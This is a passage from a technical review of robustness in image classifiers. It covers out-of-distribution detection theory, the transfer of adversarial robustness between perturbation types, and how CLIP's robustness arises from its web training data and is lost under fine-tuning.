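In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that some of this dependence is unavoidable. They call detection learnable if an algorithm trained only on familiar data gets arbitrarily close to the best possible detector as the amount of data grows, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are. If every distribution is allowed, detection is not learnable for any useful family of models.

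Suppose a model is trained only on photographs of huskies, then tested on photographs of huskies and of wolves that look exactly like them. The best policy is to accept every photograph if 10% of the new animals are wolves, and to reject every photograph if 90% are. The training data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for the AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common the unfamiliar inputs are.

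Even without such overlap, detection can be hard to learn, because a finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and a gap may contain unseen inputs of a familiar kind or unfamiliar ones. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, so a detector could in principle memorise every familiar image and reject all others, but there are about 10^7398 possible images of CIFAR-10 size.

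These theorems rule out a universal detector, but useful detectors are still possible. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable under narrower conditions, including some in which unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, also relax the requirement that one sample size be enough for every problem. Several of the negative results become positive when harder problems are allowed more data.

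### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues make a more practical objection. Softmax confidence measures how sure a network is about which familiar class to choose, and the Mahalanobis score measures how unusual an input's features are, but neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

In one experiment, a network that classified aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy was shown dogs. It had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, so their features largely overlapped, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%. Confidence can also be low for a familiar image, for instance one that contains objects from several classes. The AUROC for separating such ImageNet photographs from images of unfamiliar classes was only about 60%.

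Li and colleagues estimated how much a better score could help by training a linear classifier on features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones to train on. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet images, the classifier's AUROC was more than five points below perfect on a near test set. They call this error irreducible, although a nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, likewise suggest that computing a score from an already trained network may not be enough. Their ImageNet evidence is weaker on this point because it comes from artistic renditions of familiar classes, which a good system should accept.

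A model of the familiar data's density doesn't solve the problem either. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 can assign higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. In an example from Li and colleagues, each input is a single number, with familiar values drawn from a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar ones from a normal distribution around 2, both with standard deviation 1. Ranking values by the true familiar density gives an AUROC of about 86%, because it treats very low values as unfamiliar along with high ones. A badly wrong model centred far below zero ranks lower values as more familiar and reaches 92%. The best ranking depends on where the unfamiliar values lie, which can't be learned from the familiar data.

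This objection matters less to a developer who mainly wants the classifier to make fewer mistakes. A detection benchmark counts the rejection of an ambiguous photograph of a familiar kind as an error, but rejecting it may prevent a wrong answer. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that confidence separated a CIFAR-10 classifier's correct answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 93%, though they tested this only on images from the same source as the training data.

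## Whether robustness to one change carries over to another

A model trained to withstand one kind of change usually gains less robustness to other kinds, and it can lose accuracy on some of them. Similarly, a detector tuned to one kind of unfamiliar image often misses other kinds.

### From one attack to another

In 2017 Logan Engstrom and colleagues showed that an attacker can fool image classifiers just by rotating and shifting pictures slightly. Tramèr and Boneh ran this attack on CIFAR-10 networks in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. An ordinary network classified 5.9% of the attacked images correctly. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 raised accuracy under ℓ∞ attack from zero to 71.0%, but it raised accuracy under rotations and shifts only to about 9%. A network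 trained on rotations and shifts had no ℓ∞ robustness.

Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks on two attacks at once, running both on each training image and keeping the result with the higher loss. In the table, the attacker may use whichever attack works on a given image. The last column shows the accuracy a single network would reach if it resisted each attack as well as a network trained only on that attack.

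| Data and attacks | Trained on ℓ∞ only | Trained on the other only | Trained on both | Matching both specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 (sum of all changes) | 16.4% | 53.1% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation | 8.7% | 0.0% | 65.7% | 71.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotation | 0.2% | 0.0% | 83.8% | 91.4% |

A network trained on both attacks is five to eight points less accurate against each attack than a network trained on that attack alone. This loss is far smaller than the one a network trained on a single attack suffers under the other attack. Most of the failure to transfer therefore comes from leaving an attack out of training, and only a small part from a conflict between the two. Transfer can also work in only one direction. The network trained on ℓ1 attacks still classified 53.4% of images correctly under ℓ∞ attacks, which were not part of its training. *Adversarial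 Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) warns that restarting the attacks from random points might lower some of these figures, although Tramèr and Boneh describe using 20 restarts on CIFAR-10.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness to one attack can unavoidably conflict with robustness to another. They used an artificial setting from Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and many weak ones. A small ℓ∞ attack can reverse the weak features but not the strong one. An ℓ1 attack with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but if there are 10,000 weak features averaging 0.03, it can lower their sum of about 300 by only 2. A classifier therefore has to rely on the strong feature to withstand the ℓ∞ attack and on the weak ones to withstand the ℓ1 attack. In this setting, every classifier has an average error of at least 50% across the two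 attacks, no better than always giving the same answer.

On MNIST, training against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together gave only about 50% robust accuracy, partly because of gradient masking. The network learned to ignore any brightness below about 0.3, the ℓ∞ budget, which works well because most MNIST pixels are black. An ℓ2 budget of 2 lets an attacker turn four black pixels fully white, which exceeds the threshold. But the gradient for a black pixel is zero until its brightness reaches 0.3, so PGD has no direction to follow. A network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks also looked robust to gradient-based ℓ2 attacks, but gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to 11.3%, close to the 8.5% of an ordinary network.

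An attacker can also combine changes, for instance by rotating a picture by half the permitted angle and adding noise at half the budget. Such attacks lowered the accuracy of the networks trained on both ℓ∞ changes and rotation from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Combining ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy by only about three points.

### Attacks left out of training

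Developers cannot train on attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured how well defences cope with new ones. They adversarially trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and tested them on attacks that included warping the image, changing its JPEG coefficients, and adding fog or snow placed to do the most harm. The score for an attack A compares a network's accuracy at six strengths ε₁ to ε₆ with the best accuracy that adversarial training against A itself achieved:

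$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{best}}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

A network scores 50 if its six accuracies add up to 210 and the best accuracies add up to 420. The last column of the table averages the scores for six attacks other than ℓ∞ and ℓ2. Budgets are on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Unforeseen attacks |
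|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2, budgets 8 and 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |

Training on ℓ∞ attacks with small budgets helped considerably against the other attacks. Raising the budget from 4 to 16 improved the ℓ∞ score but lowered the others, so a developer who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have chosen the worse network. Training on ℓ2 attacks transferred better, helping against every unforeseen attack except fog. Adding ℓ∞ attacks to the ℓ2 training made almost no difference. Networks trained directly on one of the unforeseen attacks still did much better against it, scoring above 80.

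Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues extended the benchmark in a 2023 version of the paper. A summary, *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*, reports eighteen new attacks and a range of techniques that narrow the gap.

### Noise, fog and spatial frequency

Fog and noise can occur without an attacker. Ford and colleagues, who had linked adversarial examples to errors under noise, noticed that adversarial training and training on noisy images both make models more robust to noise and many kinds of blur but less robust to fog and low contrast. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues explained this pattern by spatial frequency, which is how rapidly a change varies across the image.

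Averaging neighbouring pixels can make a network robust to high-frequency changes but not to low-frequency ones. Suppose four neighbouring pixels all have a brightness of 100. A high-frequency change might turn them into 103, 97, 103 and 97, and a low-frequency one into 103, 103, 97 and 97. If a network begins by averaging pairs of neighbours, it gets 100 and 100 in the first case, which removes the change, but 103 and 97 in the second, which leaves it at full strength. Averaging also removes fine detail that could have helped the network when something disturbed the coarse pattern. This detail can be very informative. Networks trained on ImageNet photographs with only the highest frequencies left, which people can hardly see, were more than 50% accurate.

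Yin and colleagues added patterns of a single frequency and fixed ℓ2 norm to CIFAR-10 images and recorded the error rate for each frequency. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training with added noise made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) credits Tsuzuku and Sato with the same finding in 2019.

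The next table gives accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five severities. AutoAugment trains on a learned mixture of image transformations. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the test includes them.

| Test images | Ordinary | Noise training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
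| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Adversarial training raised average accuracy on a benchmark of corrupted images by 3.7 points, but its mean corruption error was 108%, worse than the ordinary network's 100%. The two results differ because mean corruption error divides a network's error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error before averaging. Adversarial training raised the error rate on images with altered brightness from 5% to 13%, which counts as an increase of more than 150%, while its large gain on shot noise counts as a decrease of less than 50%. Whether adversarial training helps on this benchmark therefore depends on the choice of average.

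Part of the loss is also unrelated to frequency, since the adversarially trained network starts nine points lower than the ordinary network on clean images. Compared with its own clean accuracy, it loses 15 points in fog, while the ordinary network loses six. At low contrast it loses only ten points, while the ordinary network loses 14. So only the fog result supports the frequency account for adversarial training, whereas both results fit it for noise training.

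The account also led to a wrong prediction about fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency patterns, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily, but not low ones, because too much of the content of natural images is in the low frequencies.

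### Reliance on backgrounds

On natural photographs, Taori and colleagues had found that adversarial training gave little or no effective robustness. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that it can do harm by making a model rely more on spurious features. They start from linear regression, where θ holds the model's weights and the attacker's best result has a simple form:

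$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y-\theta\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2=\big(|y-\theta\cdot x|+\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

The last norm is the Euclidean length of the weights for an ℓ2 attack and the sum of their absolute values for an ℓ∞ attack.

Suppose a core feature determines the label, and a spurious feature nearly always has the same value in training. A linear model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or ½ on each. An ℓ2 attacker with ε = 0.5 can shift the first model's prediction by 0.5 but the second's by only 0.35, so adversarial training favours the second model, which makes large errors when the spurious feature no longer matches the core one. An ℓ∞ attacker with the same ε can shift both predictions by 0.5, so training against it favours neither model. But if the spurious feature's values are three times as large, a model with a weight of ⅓ on that feature alone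 nearly always makes the same predictions in training, and the ℓ∞ attacker can shift them by only 0.17.

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, half trained on ℓ2 attacks and half on ℓ∞ attacks. One test replaced each photograph's background with one from the same class or from a random class. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy than an ordinary network when the background came from a random class instead of the same class. The ℓ2 network with the largest attack budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary network of the same design. On Waterbirds, the accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds was larger than an ordinary network's in all ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks. This is good evidence that ℓ2 training makes networks more sensitive to background changes, but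 the evidence for ℓ∞ training is weak, because five or six out of ten is about what chance would produce.

Their ObjectNet result is also weaker evidence than it seems. The adversarially trained networks had a lower ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy, while the same ratio for ImageNet-C stayed roughly constant. But less accurate models can have a lower ratio without any loss of effective robustness. For example, if every model's accuracy on new photographs is 1.1 times its ImageNet accuracy, minus 20 points, the ratio is 84% for a model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet and 77% for one with 60%.

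Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, worked out when training on perturbed data should harm robustness to distribution shift. They trained a linear classifier, used it to perturb the training data, trained a second classifier on the result and tested it on data without the spurious correlation. The effect depends on the strength of that correlation and on how well each feature separates the classes. Suppose the two classes average −1 and +1 on the core feature and −2 and +2 on the spurious one, with the same spread. An ℓ∞ attack of 0.5 moves every average towards zero by 0.5, which removes half of the core feature's separation but only a quarter of the spurious one's, so the second classifier will rely more on the spurious feature. If the core feature has the larger separation, the same attack makes the classifier rely more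 on the core feature.

In their calculations, ℓ∞ perturbations improved robustness to shift when the spurious correlation was moderate, or when it was strong but the core feature was easier to separate. When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate, both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations reduced robustness to shift. Standard adversarial training gave similar results, but all the experiments used linear models and synthetic data. Nobody has a good way to measure how separable core and spurious features, such as a bird and its background, are in real photographs, so developers can't yet use the result to predict how adversarial training will affect an image classifier.

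### Where robustness did carry over

These results suggest that training a network to ignore certain changes usually makes it robust only to those changes and similar ones. The ℓ2 networks of Kang and colleagues are a partial exception, because they also became more robust to warping and snow, which look nothing like small pixel changes.

AutoAugment is a clearer exception. Its designers tuned it only for clean accuracy, but it improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 corruptions. The variety of its transformations probably explains much of this, since no single way of ignoring information works for all of them. Yin and colleagues tested variety more directly by training on all the available corruptions except one and testing on the one left out. Accuracy on glass blur rose from 57% to 85%, which is unsurprising because other kinds of blur remained in training. Accuracy rose from 82% to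 90% on low contrast, but only from 90.0% to 90.6% on fog.

AugMix, which trains on mixtures of random alterations of each image and uses no adversarial examples, gave a little robustness to many changes, including attacks, but not much to worst cases. In tests by Kang and colleagues, it raised the score on unforeseen attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly raised clean accuracy. The best ℓ2 training scored more than twice as high on unforeseen attacks, and AugMix scored only 6.1 against ℓ∞ attacks.

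The most favourable result for training on adversarial examples comes from AdvProp, a method Cihang Xie and colleagues described in 2019. Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations using their average and spread. These statistics differ between attacked and clean images, and Xie and colleagues argued that using the same layers for both causes much of the accuracy loss usually seen in adversarial training. During training, AdvProp gives attacked images their own normalisation layers but shares all other parameters. Afterwards, it uses only the clean-image layers. On a large ImageNet network, it raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points, lowered the mean corruption error by 6.5 points and raised accuracy by 7 points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because an earlier network got them wrong.

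AdvProp shows that training on attacked images need not reduce accuracy on natural ones. Unlike standard adversarial training, however, it does not require the final network to handle both, because it discards the normalisation layers learned for attacked images before the network is used. The network's improved accuracy on corrupted and difficult photographs is therefore not evidence that it would withstand an attack.

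## What large-scale pretraining added and what fine-tuning removes

Most methods described so far change how a network learns from a fixed set of images. On natural photographs, they gave little or no effective robustness, which is accuracy on new data beyond what a model's score on the original test set predicts. The first large gain came in 2021 from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and text from the internet. Researchers have since disagreed about the source of the gain and found that much of it can disappear when developers adapt the model to a particular task.

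### Matching images with captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images together with the text that accompanied them online. CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training takes a batch of N images with their captions and computes the cosine similarity s_ij between every image i and every caption j. This similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The loss is low when each image is more similar to its own caption than to all the others, and each caption to its own image:

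$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

Each batch contains 32,768 image-caption pairs, so the model has to distinguish each image's caption from 32,767 wrong ones. The temperature τ, a learned parameter, controls how much small differences in similarity count. Radford and colleagues first tried training a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but matching images to whole captions was roughly twelve times as efficient.

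A user can then classify pictures without giving CLIP any labelled examples, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose caption is most similar to the picture. Suppose the similarities are 0.30 for "dog", 0.25 for "cat" and 0.20 for "car". The probability of "dog" is 58% with τ = 0.07, the value at the start of training, and 99% with τ = 0.01, the lowest value Radford and colleagues allowed.

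### The gap on shifted versions of ImageNet

The best CLIP model correctly classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test photographs, the same as ResNet-101, a network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images. CLIP was far more accurate than ResNet-101 on shifted versions of ImageNet. The table also compares two vision transformers of the same design (ViT-B/16), one trained only on ImageNet and the other a smaller CLIP model. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the figures for these two models.

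| Test set | ResNet-101 | Best CLIP | ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | ViT-B/16, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 79.2% | 64.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 66.4% | 57.8% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 33.0% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions) | 37.7% | 88.9% | 38.0% | 73.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 28.0% | 44.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 15.0% | 44.4% |
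| ImageNet-Cartoon | – | – | 66.2% | 48.2% |
| ImageNet-Drawing | – | – | 39.1% | 33.3% |
| ImageNet-C | – | – | 56.0% | 38.2% |

The ImageNet-A comparison is unfair to ResNet-101, because that set was built from photographs that a similar network had misclassified. But the other gaps are large too. Every zero-shot CLIP model did much better on new data than the trend for ImageNet models predicted, and these models reduced the difference between accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted sets by up to 75%. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also reports that OpenAI's CLIP models score well above the trend on average across five natural shifts.

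Radford and colleagues reasoned that a model that wasn't trained on ImageNet can't exploit patterns that hold only there. They cautioned that the size and variety of the training data, or the use of language, might explain the result instead.

The gain did not extend to every kind of change. In the table, the smaller CLIP model is 15 points behind its counterpart on ImageNet and 35 points ahead on ImageNet-R, but it is also behind on the last three sets, which are computer-altered ImageNet photographs. The ImageNet network had some advantage on ImageNet-C because its training included several of the same corruptions. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports more generally that CLIP models do not beat standard ones outside natural shifts.

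*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models on photographs sorted by what is unusual about them. After accounting for overall accuracy, the CLIP models did better on six of ten factors, including unusual texture, colour and size. They did worse when the object was in an unusual pose or only partly visible, and about the same when the background was unusual.

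Effective robustness is also hard to interpret for CLIP, because it is calculated with ImageNet as the in-distribution test, which is wrong for a model trained on other data. A network trained mostly on sketches, for example, would do badly on ImageNet and well on ImageNet-Sketch, so it would score very high on effective robustness without generalising to anything new. In 2023 Zhouxing Shi and colleagues proposed using a model's accuracy on several test sets, which together cover the training sources of all the models compared, to predict its accuracy on new data. By this measure, CLIP-like models had a smaller advantage.

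### Tracing the cause to the training data

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in its loss function, its use of captions, and the amount and kind of training data. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Alex Fang, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues (2022) changed these factors one at a time. They matched ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr captions to train a CLIP-style model on them. Learning from captions did not make the model more robust than an ordinary classifier. Replacing the ImageNet images with YFCC, a broader collection of Flickr photographs, changed robustness substantially. Models trained on the same data had similar effective robustness, whether they learned from captions, from labels, or from unlabelled images followed by fine-tuning. Fang and colleagues concluded that the kind of training data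 accounts for most of CLIP's robustness, and that the amount of data, the captions and the loss function have little or no effect.

Tu and colleagues found a compatible pattern in models they had not trained themselves. CLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion images from the web collection LAION followed the same trend on each visual factor, while those trained on OpenAI's data followed a different one. But *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question.

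If the data matter most, that may be because web collections already contain images like those in the tests. Radford and colleagues looked for copies of test images in their training data. The median overlap across 35 datasets was 2.2%, and removing the overlapping images rarely changed a model's measured accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In 2023 Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues went further and removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well.

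But a training set can lack every sketch in ImageNet-Sketch and still contain millions of other sketches. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the group's earlier filtered dataset, or more than 11 million images, were renditions such as drawings, paintings and graphics. The group then set out to remove all renditions.

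1. They labelled 19,000 random images from LAION as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether the picture kept fine texture.
2. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these labels and set the thresholds so that 98% of the images accepted into each group belonged there.
3. They applied the classifiers to about 200 million LAION images, which gave 57 million natural photographs and 16 million renditions.
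4. They removed wrongly placed images from the test sets in the same way.
5. They trained CLIP models from scratch on the filtered images and on random LAION samples of the same size.

The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets. Five contain natural photographs, and seven contain renditions, including ImageNet-Sketch.

| Training images, 57 million in each case | Natural photographs | Renditions |
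|---|---|---|
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural photographs with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Removing renditions from training more than halved accuracy on renditions but did not reduce accuracy on photographs. On most rendition sets, the model trained only on photographs was about 40% as accurate as the model trained on a random sample. This ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, which suggests it would hold for larger datasets, although OpenAI's original dataset was seven times as large as the biggest one tested.

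Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that training on web data creates only an illusion of generalising to new domains. That fairly describes CLIP's results on sketches and paintings, but not those on ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, where the model trained only on natural photographs had as much effective robustness as the one trained on ordinary LAION data. The experiment doesn't identify which properties of web photographs help on these three test sets. The photographs also helped a little with renditions, since models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

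### Benchmarks that no longer hold anything back

Testing domain generalisation requires a domain the model has not seen, which is hard to guarantee after web pretraining. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that the domains within each standard benchmark cluster together, and that CLIP scores highly on these benchmarks before any training on them. They therefore fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets, each scored by how much its images and class names differ from ImageNet's. Accuracy fell as this score rose, with a correlation of −0.76. The correlation was −0.61 for the class-name score alone and −0.10 for the image score alone. The test may therefore measure how well the model handles unfamiliar classes more than how well it handles unfamiliar kinds of image.

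Son and colleagues also tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, sketches and other styles. They trained the image encoder so that a small classifier could not distinguish DomainNet images from random noise, while continuing ordinary training on 595,000 other captioned images. Compared with the ordinary training alone, adding the forgetting step lowered accuracy on DomainNet's sketches from 57.2% to 45.5% and on its clip art from 67.0% to 53.0%. But it also lowered accuracy on DomainNet's photographs, from 80.7% to 73.3%, and on ImageNet by three points. The filtered training sets of Mayilvahanan and colleagues are better evidence, because making images look like noise to a network differs from never having shown them to it.

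In a simpler example, Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP correctly classified only 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits, fewer than a linear classifier on raw pixels. They found almost no images resembling these digits in CLIP's training data.

### Thirty-six models under black-box attack

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They tested the models on ImageNet photographs altered with random colour changes, two kinds of geometric mask, new backgrounds and the corruptions of ImageNet-C, and on the renditions in ImageNet-R. They measured the attack success rate, the share of images that a model first classified correctly but got wrong after the change.

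Success rates were 3.2 points lower for each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in parameters. But larger models usually train on larger datasets, and the correlation between model size and dataset size was 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, the reduction for ten times the data shrank to 0.46 points, while the reduction for ten times the parameters was still 12.5. Across the whole range of dataset sizes, the estimated reduction associated with more data therefore fell from about 13 points to about two. Most of the apparent benefit of more data may have come from model size, although a comparison of 36 models that also differ in design and training method can't separate the two effects precisely.

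Meta's DINOv2 had the lowest success rate, 10.3% for its largest version. Models trained on about 155 times as many web images had rates almost as low. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute DINOv2's result to the quality of its data. But Meta chose many of the training images for their similarity to ImageNet photographs, so the data may also have suited the test. Training set size made the most difference on ImageNet-R, as one would expect if larger web collections contain more renditions.

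None of these attacks used gradients, and most did not search for a harmful change. The results are closer to those for corruptions and other distribution shifts than to robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so they don't show that a larger model would withstand PGD.

Zimmerli and colleagues also trained three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet photographs, half of them overlaid with a mask of translucent coloured polygons. The networks withstood masks whose polygons had different numbers of sides, different spacing and a different rotation. With 5-sided and 20-sided polygons, the attack success rate was below 16% for all three networks, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Masks in new colours still caused many more errors. Training on two colour schemes instead of one reduced the problem but did not remove it. The networks had evidently learned to ignore the shapes they were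 shown and similar ones, but not masks in general.

### How fine-tuning removes the gain

Zero-shot CLIP is less accurate on a particular task than a model trained for it, so developers usually fine-tune it. Radford and colleagues tried the mildest version, a linear probe, which trains a new last layer on ImageNet and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%. Accuracy also rose on ImageNetV2, but it fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. The model lost most of its effective robustness. A probe trained on only 16 labelled images per class matched the zero-shot model on ImageNet but was less robust. Tu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ImageNet also weakens CLIP's tendency to classify objects by shape instead of texture.

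Training the whole network can do more damage. In 2022 Ananya Kumar and colleagues attributed part of this damage to feature distortion. Fine-tuning usually starts with an untrained last layer, whose early errors change the pretrained features below it. The features change for inputs like those in the fine-tuning data but not for others, so the last layer no longer works well for both.

A network with three weights is enough to show this:

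$$f(x)=v\,(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$$

Suppose pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1, and the right answer in the new task is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Setting v to 2 would solve the task, but in the fine-tuning data x₂ is always 0. If v starts at 0 and training adjusts all three weights in very small steps, v and b₁ grow together, with b₁² − v² staying at 1, until their product is 2, at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.6. The network now fits all the fine-tuning data, but b₂ is still 1, so for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 the output is about 1.25 instead of 2.

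As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues proposed training the last layer first and then the whole network. In the example, the first stage finds v = 2, which leaves no error to distort the features in the second. On average over ten distribution shifts, full fine-tuning was two points more accurate than a linear probe on in-distribution data but seven points less accurate on shifted data. Probing first and then fine-tuning beat full fine-tuning by about one point in distribution and ten points on shifted data. Distortion can't explain all of the lost robustness, because the linear probe of Radford and colleagues also lost robustness while leaving the features unchanged. A last layer can learn to rely on patterns specific to ImageNet even when the layers below it stay fixed.

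Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues (2022) proposed a method called WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the network before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

With α = 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.4 to 0.8 becomes 0.6. Averaging two unrelated networks would usually produce a useless one, but it works here because the second network started from the first. Wortsman and colleagues reported accuracy gains over earlier fine-tuning methods of four to six percentage points on five shifted versions of ImageNet and 1.6 points on ImageNet itself. The averaged network takes no longer to run than the original, but the developer has to choose α, and the best value for shifted data is hard to find without examples of that data.

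### When more pretraining leaves less robustness

Hwang and colleagues tested these methods on eight shifted versions of ImageNet. They fine-tuned a model on one version, measured the change in its accuracy on the other seven, and repeated this for each version. The table gives the average change in percentage points for four ViT-B/16 models that had also been trained on ImageNet before this fine-tuning.

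| Fine-tuning method | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21K (14 million images) | OpenAI's CLIP data | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.0 | −38.1 |
| Last layer only | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Last layer first, then all | +2.3 | −2.6 | −36.9 | −37.1 |
| Weight averaging (WiSE-FT) | +3.6 | +1.7 | −18.1 | −21.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the LAION-2B model was the most robust of the four, averaging about 61% accuracy on the eight sets, compared with 43% for the ImageNet-only model. After fine-tuning, its average fell to about 23%, while the ImageNet-only model averaged 44%. Among CLIP models that had not been trained on ImageNet, those pretrained on more data also lost more accuracy. A smaller transformer lost 7 points when pretrained on 100 million LAION images, 24 with 400 million and 33 with two billion.

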